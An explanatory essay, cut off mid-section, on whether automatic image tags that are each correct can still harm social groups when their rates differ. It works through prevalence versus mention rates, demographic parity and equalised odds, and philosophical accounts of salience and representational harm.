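# Can correct image tags harm social groups when they are distributed unevenly?

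## What image tags are and how correct tags can differ between groups

An image tag is a word or short phrase that a person or system attaches to a picture to describe something in it, such as "beach", "dog" or "necktie". Since 2016, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies have offered software that tags pictures automatically, and it often tags pictures of different social groups differently. Some of these tags are false, and few people defend those, but people disagree about whether an uneven pattern of tags can do harm when every tag is true. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that it can harm a group by portraying it differently. Others hold that a true label, applied by the same standard to everyone, cannot be unfair.

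### What a tagger does

A typical image tagger has a vocabulary of thousands of words. It gives each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the word is to fit a given picture, and returns the words that score highest. Microsoft's *Image tagging*, part of the manual for the company's service, shows the output for a photograph of a blue house and its front yard. The 23 tags range from "grass" at 0.996 to "landscaping" at 0.854. They include "house", "home", "cottage" and "farmhouse", but not "blue", which would be correct.

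The length of the list depends partly on settings. Google's service returns ten results unless the customer asks for another number, according to Google Cloud. Amazon's service leaves out labels below 55% confidence by default but can return up to 1,000, according to AWS's *Rekognition / Client / detect_labels*. In practice the lists are short. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) got an average of 5.3 labels per picture from Google's service, and they point out that any picture has an enormous number of correct labels.

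Katzman and colleagues define image tagging as describing the salient aspects of a picture, where salience means how strongly a feature stands out to someone compared with other features. Object recognition has a different aim. For example, a system that recognises objects for a partly self-driving car should find every obstacle, because the car has to avoid all of them. Tags also cover actions, facial expressions and social groups as well as objects, and their reader is usually a person.

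*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead defines tagging as giving a picture all its relevant labels, which makes completeness part of the task. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022), written by four people who also worked on the Katzman paper, acknowledges that real taggers mostly return the tags with the highest confidence, whether or not these are the most salient. It notes that Google's service had separate fields for confidence and "topicality", meaning relevance to the picture, but reported the same number in both. A missing tag may therefore only reflect a low score, even where a reader would take it to mean that the thing was unimportant.

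### Where the tags go

Tags let people search pictures by typing words. Microsoft gives the example of a photo-sharing app whose users look for particular photos others have posted. The app can use the tags in a search without anyone reading them.

Blind users get a picture's content from its tags. Screen readers read aloud a text description, called alt text, but many pictures lack one. Facebook (2021) described a system that writes the missing descriptions using more than 1,200 concepts and begins each with "May be". The company left out concepts that its models could not identify reliably, because screen-reader users had told it that accuracy mattered most. By October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind (2025) listed Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Microsoft Office among the places where software writes alt text.

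In image search, tags may appear on the picture itself. *Scaling Taxonomy-Free Image Labeling with Generative AI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Pinterest that sorts pictures into clusters of about 2,000 similar-looking pictures. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and writes text, writes phrases describing a few representative pictures from each cluster, and the system applies those phrases to every other picture in the cluster. A user who sees "earth tones" or "linen pants" on an outfit can click the phrase to find more of the same. Human raters judged only 4% of the phrases irrelevant.

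General models are replacing specialised taggers with fixed vocabularies. Microsoft will shut down its image-analysis service in September 2028 and is pointing most of its customers to generative models. Google's photo search already runs on its Gemini models (McHugh-Johnson, 2026, *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos*). The problem remains with these newer models, because a generative model that describes a portrait in six words still leaves out most of what is true of it.

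### Correct tags, precision and recall

A tag is correct if people who look at the picture judge it to be true of the picture. Two standard measures of a tagger are precision, the share of attached tags that are correct, and recall, the share of true tags that the tagger attached. Attaching "dog" to a picture of a cat lowers precision, and attaching nothing to a picture of a dog lowers recall. If people accept all 23 tags for the blue house and can think of 200 words that would be true of it, precision is 100% and recall is 11.5%.

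The figure of 200 is arbitrary, which is a problem for recall because someone has to decide which words were candidates. Xie and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen3-VL, on a well-known set of photographs with a fixed list of 80 everyday objects. When they asked about one object at a time, the smaller version of the model reached 76% precision and 92% recall. When they showed it the whole list at once, precision fell to 66% and recall rose to 95%. Those recall figures are high because the list is short. When they asked an open question about a street scene, the model's answers included "van" and "banner". The researchers grant that these were not strictly wrong, but they had no use for them because neither word was on the list.

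Developers trade precision against recall by changing the confidence threshold. Microsoft suggests high precision for the photo-sharing app, where a false tag makes search results worse, and high recall for insurance claims, where a human reviewer can remove mistakes. Facebook chose precision for blind users. Neither measure shows whether omissions are spread evenly across groups. A tagger can have perfect precision and the same overall recall as another tagger while omitting one kind of true tag for women and another kind for men.

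### Prevalence and mention rate

Uneven omissions are visible only in the tag distribution, meaning how often each tag is attached to pictures of a given social group. When all the tags are correct, two quantities determine this distribution. Prevalence is the share of a group's pictures that a tag would correctly describe, whether or not it is attached. The mention rate is the share of those pictures that have the tag.

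Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, made the same split for labels written by people. People call a yellow scooter yellow but seldom say so of a banana, because bananas usually are. A model that learns from such labels will learn the habit along with the colour. So the researchers trained one classifier to estimate whether a thing is visibly present in a picture (with probability *v*) and another to estimate whether a person would mention it. The probability *h* that the label appears is then

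*h* = *r*₁ × *v* + *r*₀ × (1 − *v*),

where *r*₁ is the chance of a mention if the thing is present and *r*₀ the chance of a mention if it is absent. If every tag is correct, nobody mentions what is absent, *r*₀ is zero, and only the first term is left.

For a whole group, counting is enough. Take *N* pictures of the group, of which the tag would be true of *T*, and let the tagger attach it to *A*. If every tag is correct, all *A* pictures are among the *T*, and so

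*A*/*N* = (*T*/*N*) × (*A*/*T*),

or in words: tag rate = prevalence × mention rate. If two groups have different tag rates, then they differ in prevalence, in mention rate, or in both.

Two invented examples show how much these cases can differ. Each has 100 portraits of women and 100 of men, and every tag is correct.

| Invented portraits | Women (100) | Men (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hair visible | 98 | 90 |
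| "Hairstyle" attached | 54 | 4 |
| Mention rate of "hairstyle" | 54/98 = 55% | 4/90 = 4% |
| Necktie visible | 0 | 90 |
| "Necktie" attached | 0 | 45 |
| Mention rate of "necktie" | undefined | 45/90 = 50% |

In the first example, the gap in tag rates is 50 percentage points, and most of it comes from the difference in mention rates. A few more of the men are bald, but the resulting difference in visible hair accounts for only about half a point to four and a half points, depending on which group's mention rate is applied to both. If the tagger attached "hairstyle" to women's visible hair at the men's rate, about 4.4 women would get the tag instead of 54, and the gap would shrink to less than half a point. If it tagged men's visible hair at the women's rate, about 49.6 men would get the tag, and the gap would be 4.4 points.

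The necktie gap is nearly as large, at 45 points, and all of it comes from prevalence. No woman in the example wears a necktie. The mention rate for women is therefore undefined, and it makes no difference what one imagines it to be, since zero times anything is zero. A reader who saw only the tags, 54 against 4 and 0 against 45, could not tell that the two gaps have different origins. Somebody has to look at the pictures and count. (The invented figures loosely follow what Schwemmer and colleagues found in official portraits of members of the US Congress.)

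Schwemmer and colleagues describe one way that mention rates can come to differ between groups. Suppose that all the men in a tagger's training pictures wear suits and none of the women do. The tagger may then compute a low probability for "suit" whenever a picture has features that go with women in its training data, such as long hair. If it is shown a woman in a suit, that probability may fall below the cutoff, and the tagger will leave "suit" out. This omission adds no false tag, and it can happen without anyone deciding that women's suits are unimportant.

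### Two parity conditions

Demographic parity means attaching a tag equally often to pictures of each group. Both invented examples violate it, the first by 54 to 4 and the second by 0 to 45.

Conditional demographic parity requires a tagger to attach a tag equally often to pictures of each group *when the pictures have the same content*. Schwemmer and colleagues introduced this condition to the study of image labels. In their example, if men and women in a sample wear suits at equal rates, an unbiased tagger would return "suit" equally often for each. If the tags are correct and "same content" means only that the tagged thing is visible, the condition amounts to equal mention rates. The hairstyle example badly violates it, with mention rates of 55% and 4%. The necktie example does not violate it, because the only content the two groups share there is the absence of a necktie, and the tagger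 never attaches "necktie" to those pictures.

A tagger can pass the first test and fail the second. In a third invented set of portraits, 40 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men wear glasses, and the tagger correctly attaches "glasses" to 20 of each. The tag rates are both 20%, but the mention rates are 50% for women and 25% for men. When all tags are correct, both rates can match across groups only if the attribute is equally common in both groups or the tagger never uses the tag. Demographic parity for neckties would therefore require either false tags on women or no necktie tags on anyone.

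Researchers have to choose how closely two pictures must match to count as having "the same content", and that choice can change their conclusion about whether groups are treated differently. For example, a necktie that fills the middle of a portrait is easier to detect than one at the edge of a crowd. Wang and colleagues, who studied one-sentence captions rather than tags, controlled for the size and position of the 500 most common kinds of object. They still found that captions correctly mentioned ties less often when the largest person in the picture was a woman, and dresses less often when that person was a man. However, their controls did not account for who was wearing the dress, and some of the dresses belonged to people in the background. The researchers acknowledge that leaving those out may have been right.

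### Harmful, unfair and wrong

The debate involves two kinds of harm, a distinction Katzman and colleagues take from earlier work by Solon Barocas and others. Allocational harm comes from unfairly denying a group's members opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. Representational harm is damage to a social group's standing caused by how the group is depicted or described. Suppose a conference organiser searches a photo archive for "businessperson" and finds only men, because the tagger seldom attached that word to women in business. A woman who loses a speaking slot this way has suffered an allocational harm. If people who use the archive come to think of business as something men do, even women with no picture in the archive would suffer a representational harm. Taggers seldom decide who gets a job or a loan, so the argument about correct tags is mostly about representational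 harm.

Tags can differ between groups without causing harm of either kind. If a tagger attached "beach" to more pictures of one group than of another, the two groups would appear in different lights, but it is hard to see whose standing would suffer. This is why Wang and colleagues speak of a *less favourable* light, and anyone who alleges representational harm has to explain what is unfavourable about the pattern.

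In this report, a practice is harmful if it leaves a person or group worse off, and unfair if it treats people differently without a good enough reason. A practice can be one without being the other. "Necktie" tags attached at the same rate to everybody's neckties look fair, but they might still strengthen the idea that people in authority are men who wear ties. "Hairstyle" tags attached by a double standard look unfair even if no one ever reads the index that contains them. The definition of representational harm, unlike that of allocational harm, does not include "unfairly", so a person can believe that correct tags cause representational harm without accusing the tagger of unfairness.

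"Wrong" also has two meanings. A wrong tag is usually a false one, and none of the tags in the examples is false. But people also call a practice wrong when they mean that nobody should engage in it, and harm or unfairness alone doesn't make a practice wrong in that sense. A description service might harm a group's standing slightly and help blind users a great deal, and its developers could be right to keep it running. The accuracy view, that a true label applied by the same standard to everyone cannot be unfair, is only about unfairness. Whether it even covers the hairstyle tags depends on whether "the same standard" applies only to deciding if a word is true of a picture, or also to deciding when to attach a true word.

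## The view that correct tags can still harm a group

Katzman and colleagues hold that a tagger can harm a group without attaching a single false word to anyone. They make the argument in pieces across their paper. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Many words are true of any picture, and a tagger attaches only a few. Its purpose is to attach the words for salient things, so a tag marks what it names as worth mentioning.
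2. People read tags, and what they read affects what they notice and how they understand the world.
3. Some taggers attach profession tags more often to pictures of men, and appearance tags more often to pictures of women.
4. From this pattern, readers learn that profession matters most about men and appearance matters most about women.
5. That lesson is a stereotype, and it helps to keep women in a lower position in society.
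6. The pattern therefore harms women as a group, even if every tag is correct.

Much of this depends on facts from outside the paper. The pattern of professions and appearance comes from the audit by Schwemmer and colleagues, so it holds at least for the services they tested. Katzman and colleagues also make the psychological claim that readers learn from tags what matters, but they cite no experiment for it.

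On this view, stereotypes are "over-generalized beliefs about social groups that reproduce harmful social hierarchies". Every stereotype is therefore harmful by definition, and no experiment is needed to show that stereotypes lower a group's standing. It is harder to show that a given pattern of tags teaches a stereotype in this sense. That seems easier for professions and looks than for "beach", since people get income and authority from their jobs and seldom from their hair.

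### Four kinds of harm, all to groups

Stereotyping is one of four kinds of representational harm that Katzman and colleagues describe, and they don't claim that the list is complete. Taggers can also *reify* groups by treating a social category as natural, fixed and visible in a person's appearance. They can *demean* a group by suggesting that its members deserve less respect, or *erase* it by failing to acknowledge the group or things associated with its identity.

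Most of Katzman and colleagues' examples involve tags that are false or insulting, such as "nurse" on pictures of female doctors. But correct tags could also do each kind of harm. Even if onlookers agree with every "woman" tag, the tags may strengthen the belief that anyone can tell a person's gender from their face. A tagger might also give dishes from rich countries their specific names but tag dishes from poor countries only as "food". Katzman and colleagues count this as erasure, even though "food" is correct for every dish.

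Their example of "beautiful" is harder to classify. Suppose a tagger applies the word to fewer pictures of Black people than of white people. They argue that this casts Black people as worthy of less esteem and reinforces harmful beliefs about which looks count as beautiful. But a tag is correct if people who look at the picture judge it to be true, and people judge beauty partly by standards they have absorbed from those around them. If a panel of judges calls fewer of one group's portraits beautiful, a tagger could follow the panel's judgments with perfect precision and equal mention rates, and the whole gap would come from prevalence. If the panel finds both groups equally beautiful and the tagger mentions it less often for one of them, the gap comes from the mention rate. The harm would be much the same in both cases, since readers see only that the tag is rarer for one group.

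Some researchers would reject the example because they think nobody can determine attractiveness from a picture. In their view, no "beautiful" tag is correct, so the example is irrelevant to whether correct tags can harm a group.

In all four kinds, the harm falls on the group and not on the person pictured, because Katzman and colleagues use "representational harm" to mean harm to a group's standing, which affects every member. A congresswoman whose portrait is tagged "hairstyle" does have a hairstyle, and she may not mind the word. Any fault appears only when someone compares her tags with those of many other people. Katzman and colleagues contrast this group harm with the harm to an individual when a system labels them a man or a woman without asking. The individual loses a say in how others identify them, although a pattern of such labels can also harm a group.

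On this view, no one can trace the harm to a single tag. Deleting "hairstyle" from one portrait would change almost nothing, and a developer who checked the tags one by one would find no mistakes.

### Where the idea comes from

Katzman and colleagues take the distinction between allocational and representational harm from *The Problem With Bias*, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented in 2017. Crawford also discussed the subject that year in *The Trouble with Bias*, a keynote at a large machine-learning conference. Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning had dealt with decisions such as hiring and lending. Katzman and colleagues cite both 2017 works for the point that systems that process images or language seldom make such decisions.

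They take the link between representational harm and social hierarchy from a 2020 survey of research on bias in language systems, led by Su Lin Blodgett. Barocas, Wallach and Blodgett also co-wrote the Katzman paper. Because one group of researchers developed the idea over several years, the agreement between these works is not independent support for it.

One of the paper's examples of representational harm is a search engine that returns more pictures of men than of women for "doctor". Every picture in such results could show a real doctor, so the concept already covered correct labels that were unevenly distributed before anyone applied it to image taggers.

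In their paper, Katzman and colleagues twice present the claim that uneven tags are harmful, but they endorse it only the second time. They first sort existing measurements of bias in taggers into five families, one of which compares the distribution of tags between groups. They write that researchers who make such comparisons believe different distributions are harmful even if the tags are correct, because the distributions portray the groups differently. They then criticise the measurements in all five families because, in their view, researchers treat some property of a tagger as self-evidently bad and rarely connect it to a concrete harm.

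When they later make the claim in their own name, they narrow it by adding a reason. They argue that correct profession and appearance tags are harmful because these tags cast men and women in different lights *by perpetuating a stereotype*. A gap in tag rates therefore gives them a reason to look for a stereotype. If they find none, they can call the gap harmful only if it demeans or erases a group, as with "beautiful" and "food".

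### Seen as a woman first

Even the narrower claim is flawed, because Katzman and colleagues define stereotypes as beliefs, but the stereotype they describe concerns what is salient. A reader might know that congresswomen have a profession, hold no false belief about them, and still think of their hair first. The philosophers Ella Whiteley and Jessie Munton have argued that there can be something wrong with this pattern of attention.

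*A Woman First and a Philosopher Second* (Whiteley 2023) starts from complaints. The painter Jean-Michel Basquiat said, "I am not a Black Artist. I am an artist." An anonymous philosopher wrote that people will see a woman in her field as a woman first and a philosopher second. Nathan Liu, who is blind, got perfect grades, acted in plays and joined clubs, but other people still saw him as "the blind kid". Rebecca Buxton and Lisa Whiting wrote a book to win recognition for women philosophers, then found it in their local bookshop under women and gender studies. This last case is very close to image tagging. The shelf label was true of the book, but Buxton and Whiting complained that the shop had preferred it to "philosophy".

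Whiteley argues that these people suffer from a "relative attentional surplus on the wrong property". Whiteley borrows the philosopher Sebastian Watzl's account of attention as the activity of ordering one's mental states so that some are central and others peripheral. For someone who meets a tiger in the woods, for example, the sight of the tiger takes priority over the sight of the trees. Whiteley uses four distinctions to classify the ways this ordering can go wrong, and applies them to Monika Korra, a Norwegian runner who survived a kidnapping and rape and wants people to know her as a runner.

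- **Content and manner.** The content is what someone attends to, which may be a person, a group or a property of either. In Korra's case the contents are two of her properties, that she runs and that she experienced rape. The manner is how someone attends to the content. It can be a matter of quality, as when attention is loving or creepy, or of quantity.
- **Surplus and deficit.** Korra's rape gets too much attention, which is a surplus, and her running gets too little, which is a deficit.
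- **Relative and absolute.** People who think of both but think of the rape more have the relative amounts wrong. At the absolute extremes are fixation, where someone attends to nothing else, and omission, where someone ignores a thing completely.
- **Instrumental and constitutive.** Attention is instrumentally bad if it leads to something bad, such as a damaged career. It is constitutively bad if it is bad in itself, whatever follows from it.

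The profession and appearance tags fit this scheme fairly well. They describe properties of people, and the complaint is about quantity, namely an alleged surplus of tags about women's looks and a deficit of tags about their work. One difference is that a tag is either attached or absent, so the deficit is absolute for a single portrait without a profession tag. It becomes relative only over many portraits.

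Whiteley calls attention to a trait a "surplus" if that amount of attention is morally problematic. Tag rates alone therefore can't establish a surplus, and the account needs a separate reason to call the attention problematic. Whiteley mentions harm to careers and people's wish to have others recognise their chosen identity, but relies mainly on respect for personhood. Some traits, such as a career, usually show a person as someone who reasons, chooses and pursues their own goals. Other traits, such as having suffered a crime, usually don't, and Whiteley argues that putting them first is a subtle form of disrespect.

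Drawing attention to someone's body or race isn't always wrong. A doctor does nothing wrong by attending mainly to a patient's body, and drawing attention to a chief executive's Blackness may give other Black people a role model. Whiteley accepts that it depends on context, and that being Black or being a woman can itself express someone's personhood in the right setting. Social position matters too. A white hipster who wants everyone to notice his beard probably isn't wronged when they don't. To the objection that these wrongs are too small to matter, Whiteley replies that slight wrongs are hard to challenge because people barely notice them, and that they add up when the same people meet them routinely.

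These concessions make the account hard to apply to a tagger, which may give a portrait the same tags wherever it is used. The tag "hairstyle" is what a reader needs in a hairdresser's catalogue, but it looks like a slight in an archive of legislators. It is also odd to treat a hairstyle as unrelated to personhood, since most people choose theirs. The complaint has to be that hair is unrelated to personhood *in an official portrait*, which is taken because of the sitter's office. That seems right for portraits of members of Congress, but holiday photos would need a separate argument.

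The testimonies also differ. Whiteley notes that an American employment organisation once recommended "person who is blind" over "blind person" because it puts the person first. The organisation later dropped the recommendation and now suggests asking people what they prefer, and some disabled people reject person-first wording. In later work, Whiteley argues that testimony should keep a primary role in this research because other methods tend to inherit the blind spots that hide the problem. That is a fair reason to take the complaints seriously, but they concern colleagues, critics, teachers and a bookshop, so they don't establish how people feel about labels from software.

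*Harmful salience perspectives* (Whiteley 2022) describes a man, Terry, who notices and remembers what men say and how their faces look, but with women more often notices and remembers their figures. He also remembers women's remarks and quirks, but less readily. Whiteley argues that this habit may set off objectifying beliefs and actions, because the culture around him makes such beliefs readily accessible, and that it is disrespectful in itself, even if he never acts on it. Unlike the complaints about race or disability, Terry's habit follows the same pattern as the tags, because it favours men's contributions and women's looks, and it concerns women in general.

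### Accurate statistics and misplaced salience

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, asks what could be wrong with believing an accurate statistic about a group. The question is about knowledge more than respect. Munton answers it by separating accuracy from *projectability*. A statistic is projectable if we can reliably extend it to new cases. People who believe a statistic also have an implicit idea of the circumstances in which it would hold, and that idea can be mistaken even if the number is right.

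Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, the write-up of a podcast interview, illustrates this with dogs. Suppose most Dalmatians in Britain are infertile because their owners have had them spayed. Someone who knows only the statistic might tell a friend not to bother spaying her Dalmatian, since it is probably infertile already. The write-up also gives Munton's example that women make up roughly 20% of American students majoring in science and engineering. The figure may be accurate, but it is a poor guide to what women would choose if nobody expected those subjects to attract men.

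Munton (2023) argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that fitting beliefs closely to the evidence may help people know the actual world while making it harder for them to learn how the world could be. She concludes that it can sometimes be reasonable to neglect an accurate statistic about a group.

This applies most directly to gaps that come from prevalence. In the invented portraits, only men wore neckties, and the tagger treated every visible necktie alike. A reader could correctly learn that the people with neckties were men, and then wrongly conclude that positions of authority naturally go to men. But someone who looked at the same portraits without tags could make the same mistake. Projectability explains how accurate information can mislead, but it gives no reason to blame the tagger in particular.

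Gaps that come from mention rates are different, because the tags need not add up to an accurate statistic. In the hairstyle example, most of the men had visible hair, but the tagger attached "hairstyle" to very few of them. Counting those tags would badly understate how many men have hair, though nobody would be fooled, since everyone knows that men have hair. But suppose an archive holds equal numbers of male and female executives and the tagger attaches "executive" mostly to the men. A reader may well conclude that few of the women are executives, which is false even though every tag is correct. Ordinary false beliefs could therefore explain some of the harm that Katzman and colleagues describe, without any special theory of salience.

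Munton argues in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* (2023) that prejudice can consist entirely in which information about a group comes to mind most easily. She calls this ordering a *salience structure*, and holds that people are prejudiced against a group if their salience structure is unduly organised around it. All the information may be accurate and well founded, and the person need not feel any hostility or act on the prejudice.

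In her example, retold in Hear This Idea, Esther is an unexceptional child with loving parents. They know both her faults and her virtues, but they think of the virtues first, and this is part of loving her. Someone who knows both good and bad things about an ethnic group and always thinks of the bad ones first has a similar bias in the opposite direction.

The word "unduly" is difficult because some information ought to come to mind first, and Munton means her standard to be about knowledge, so an ordering cannot be undue simply because it is bad for the group. Her book, *Priority and Prejudice* (2025), argues that prejudice can arise purely from how someone orders or neglects information, and it has a chapter on search engines. Munton also writes there of minimising the practical disadvantages of "epistemically optimal salience structures". She seems to concede that the best ordering for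 knowledge can still disadvantage somebody. If so, a tagger could order information as well as possible for its users and still leave a group worse off. Katzman and colleagues could call that a harm, but it would not be prejudice in Munton's sense.

### From people's attention to machine tags

Whiteley and Munton are writing about minds, but an image tagger doesn't pay attention to anything. It cannot disrespect a congresswoman, and it has no thoughts about women that a salience structure could organise.

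One can reply that words may be objectionable because of what they draw other people's attention to. Whiteley makes this point about Basquiat, whose complaint was, on its face, about what others called him. Calling him a "Black artist" is a problem at least partly because it leads the audience to think of his race first. *Order-Based Salience Patterns in Language* (Whiteley 2024) lists several ways words can do this, including mentioning a thing, repeating it and putting it first. Attaching a tag mentions something, and putting the same tag on portrait after portrait repeats it. If an app lists tags by confidence, it puts some words ahead of others, so two groups could get exactly the same words in a different order and come across differently.

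This reply doesn't require a speaker with a mind. If a computer had chosen the shelf for Buxton and Whiting's book, customers would have found it in the same place and drawn the same conclusions. But the reply weakens the charge, because what Whiteley considers bad in itself is one person's attention to another, and a tagger can only help to bring that about. Its tags are then bad only as a means, and only to the extent that readers respond to them. The claim that the tags are bad regardless of readers needs another argument.

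How readers respond may depend on what they take a tag to be. In *Search engines, white ignorance, and the social epistemology of technology*, Habgood-Coote asks whether a search engine is a source of testimony or a device that filters for relevance, and the same question applies to taggers. If tags are testimony, "suit" means that the picture shows a suit, whereas if they are filters, it means that the picture is worth showing to someone looking for suits. On the filter reading, leaving the word out would suggest that the suit is unimportant.

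But a reader who knows that taggers drop words with low scores can attribute the omission to the software's low confidence. Facebook's "May be" encourages that explanation. The argument of Katzman and colleagues therefore applies most strongly to people who read tags as though a thoughtful person had chosen them, and less strongly to people who know how taggers work, unless repetition affects them anyway.

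### Does anyone meet the pattern?

Audits compare hundreds or thousands of pictures, but most readers see one at a time. A blind user who hears "hairstyle" in the description of one congresswoman cannot tell that the same system seldom uses the word for congressmen. If the harm depended on readers noticing the pattern, it would affect very few of them.

People might absorb a skewed pattern of tags without noticing. Hear This Idea describes Munton's interest in how the visual system uses what it has often encountered to fill gaps in what the eye receives. If those past encounters are a skewed sample, the result can look like prejudice even though the visual system is working as well as it can. The comparison shows how someone could learn from a pattern without ever seeing all of it, but it proves nothing about tags, because reading differs from seeing.

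The size of the gap would then matter a lot. At the invented rates of 54% and 4%, a user who hears the tags for 50 women and 50 men can expect "hairstyle" about 27 times for the women and twice for the men. At rates of 12% and 8%, the expected counts are 6 and 4, a difference users probably wouldn't notice. A small gap could still matter if it slightly changed the views of millions of users, since a group's standing depends on what many people think. Such an effect would be hard to detect or rule out.

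Search shows the pattern more directly. The conference organiser who searches an archive for "businessperson" sees a whole page of men at once. The organiser reads no tags, so this is not quite the process that Katzman and colleagues describe, but the organiser gets the same impression of who holds such jobs. The organiser also cannot correct that impression, because the women whose pictures lack the tag never appear in the results.

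A single tag might also be enough. In *Harmful salience perspectives*, Whiteley draws on experiments with question wording to argue that a small shift of emphasis can activate a stereotype people already have. The tag "hairstyle" on one woman's portrait could then do some harm even if the reader sees no other picture. But this explanation makes the uneven distribution less important. If the word activates a stereotype about women whenever it appears on a woman's portrait, it will do so even when the tagger attaches it to men equally often.

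## The view that accurate labels cannot be unfair

The accuracy view concerns how the tagger treats the people in the pictures, whereas most of the harms described so far depend on what readers make of the tags. Suppose an archive holds 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and a hard hat is visible on 30 of the men and 5 of the women. A tagger attaches "hard hat" to only those 35 pictures. The five women in hard hats got the tag just as the men did, and the other 95 women have no claim to a tag that would be false of them. If nobody pictured has grounds for complaint, it is hard to see whom the tagger has treated unfairly.

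This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The researchers who come closest to it write about predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, or about beliefs, such as people's guesses about graduation rates. Most of them also do not conclude that accuracy is enough for fairness.

### What people say about fair tags

Members of the public have also linked the fairness of tags to their accuracy. In *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) asked 320 people in the United States to imagine a dating site that uses automatic tags to help users search profiles. Each participant saw one portrait and two lists of tags, one from crowdworkers and one from the commercial tagger Clarifai, and explained which list was "more fair". Accuracy was the most common reason, appearing in 214 of the 320 explanations. One participant wrote, "Number 2 is fair as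 the description is more accurate".

This is weaker support than it looks. In an early trial, Clarifai's lists had included "man" and "child" for portraits of women, and many participants complained about those words. These tags were false, and almost everyone objects to false tags. The researchers then removed all tags for gender and age, partly so that people would not equate fairness with accuracy. But they counted a preference for "blue eyes" over "eye" as a remark about accuracy, although both tags are true of a blue-eyed person. And since each participant saw only one portrait, nobody was judging a difference between groups.

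Some participants seem to have rejected the accuracy view. In 45 explanations, they discussed whether the words were rude, offensive or kind, sometimes citing tags such as "big lips" and "shiny skin", which may well have been correct. *To "see" is to stereotype* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by much the same team, mentions an "accuracy-fairness trade-off" in its subtitle. If the accuracy view is right, there is no such trade-off, at least where the same standard applies to everyone.

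### The perfect predictor

A better argument comes from research on lending. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that if one group defaults more often than another, even a lender who knew exactly who would repay would fail this test. Such a perfect predictor, they write, "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since its predictions always match what happens.

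They propose a condition called *equalised odds* instead. Let *Y* be the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), *Ŷ* the prediction and *A* the person's group. Equalised odds holds if *Ŷ* is independent of *A* once *Y* is known. For men and women and a yes-or-no prediction, that means

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = men, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = women, *Y* = *y*), for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.

The equation compares true positive rates (the share of real cases that the predictor finds) when *y* = 1, and false positive rates (the share of non-cases that it wrongly marks) when *y* = 0. For a "hard hat" tag, *Y* = 1 means that a hard hat is visible, and *Ŷ* = 1 means that the tagger attaches the tag.

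| Invented archive | Men (100) | Women (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard hat visible | 30 | 5 |
| "Hard hat" attached | 30 | 5 |
| Tag rate | 30% | 5% |
| True positive rate | 30/30 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% |
| False positive rate | 0/70 = 0% | 0/95 = 0% |

The flawless tagger misses demographic parity by 25 percentage points and satisfies equalised odds exactly.

The tagger could reach parity only by making mistakes. Suppose it tags *k* pictures of each group "hard hat", where *k* is between 5 and 30. Since only 5 of the women and 30 of the men wear hard hats, at least *k* − 5 of the women's tags must be false, and at least 30 − *k* of the men's hard hats must go untagged. That makes at least 25 mistakes for any *k* in this range, and more outside it. Parity would not make the tagger fair either, because a tagger could satisfy it by tagging five men in hard hats and five bareheaded women. Hardt and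 colleagues make the same point about a lender who picks qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other.

So demographic parity looks like a poor test of fairness for hard hats. But the perfect predictor finds every real case, and a tagger whose tags are all correct may miss some. Correct tags guarantee only a false positive rate of zero. Equalised odds also requires equal true positive rates, which for tags are the mention rates. The invented "hairstyle" tagger attaches no false tags, but it fails equalised odds badly because its mention rates are 55% for women and 4% for men. One can reply that a tagger has to choose among true words, so leaving one out is no mistake, but then the comparison with a perfect predictor no longer helps.

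Hardt and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that applying "the same standard" to everyone is enough. They studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and worked out what would happen if a lender used a single cutoff for all applicants. Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. The cutoff therefore failed equalised odds, even though it was literally the same standard for everyone. A tagger with one confidence threshold could fail in the same way if it gave lower scores to women's hard hats, as in the earlier example of suits.

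Satisfying equalised odds also reduces a lender's profit. In the same data, a lender would earn 80.2% of the maximum profit under equalised odds, compared with 69.8% if it approved equal shares of each racial group and 92.8% under *equal opportunity*, which requires only equal true positive rates. For correct tags, equal opportunity and equalised odds are the same condition, because the false positive rate is zero for every group.

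Hardt and colleagues don't think that passing their test proves a system fair. They describe two imaginary scenarios. In the first, the best score combines a person's group membership with something like their financial history, which looks like profiling. In the second, the best score uses only something like income, which happens to differ between the groups. They choose numbers that give outcomes, groups and scores the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore produce the same result for both scores, even though one seems fairer. The equivalent for tags would be two systems with identical results, one that recognises hard hats and one that partly relies on recognising men.

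The perfect-predictor argument also assumes that there is a correct answer to predict. People can agree on whether a picture shows a hard hat, but they can't settle whether "beautiful" is correct in the same way, because the judges may be prejudiced. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measurement of an outcome may be biased before anyone tries to predict it. The argument therefore applies only to fairly plain tags, though there are many of these.

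### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness doesn't require equalised odds either. He starts from a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The tool's defenders answered that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Several researchers then proved that no predictor can satisfy all the attractive statistical criteria at once, unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the predictions are perfect. Hedden concludes that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness, though many others concluded that fair prediction is impossible.

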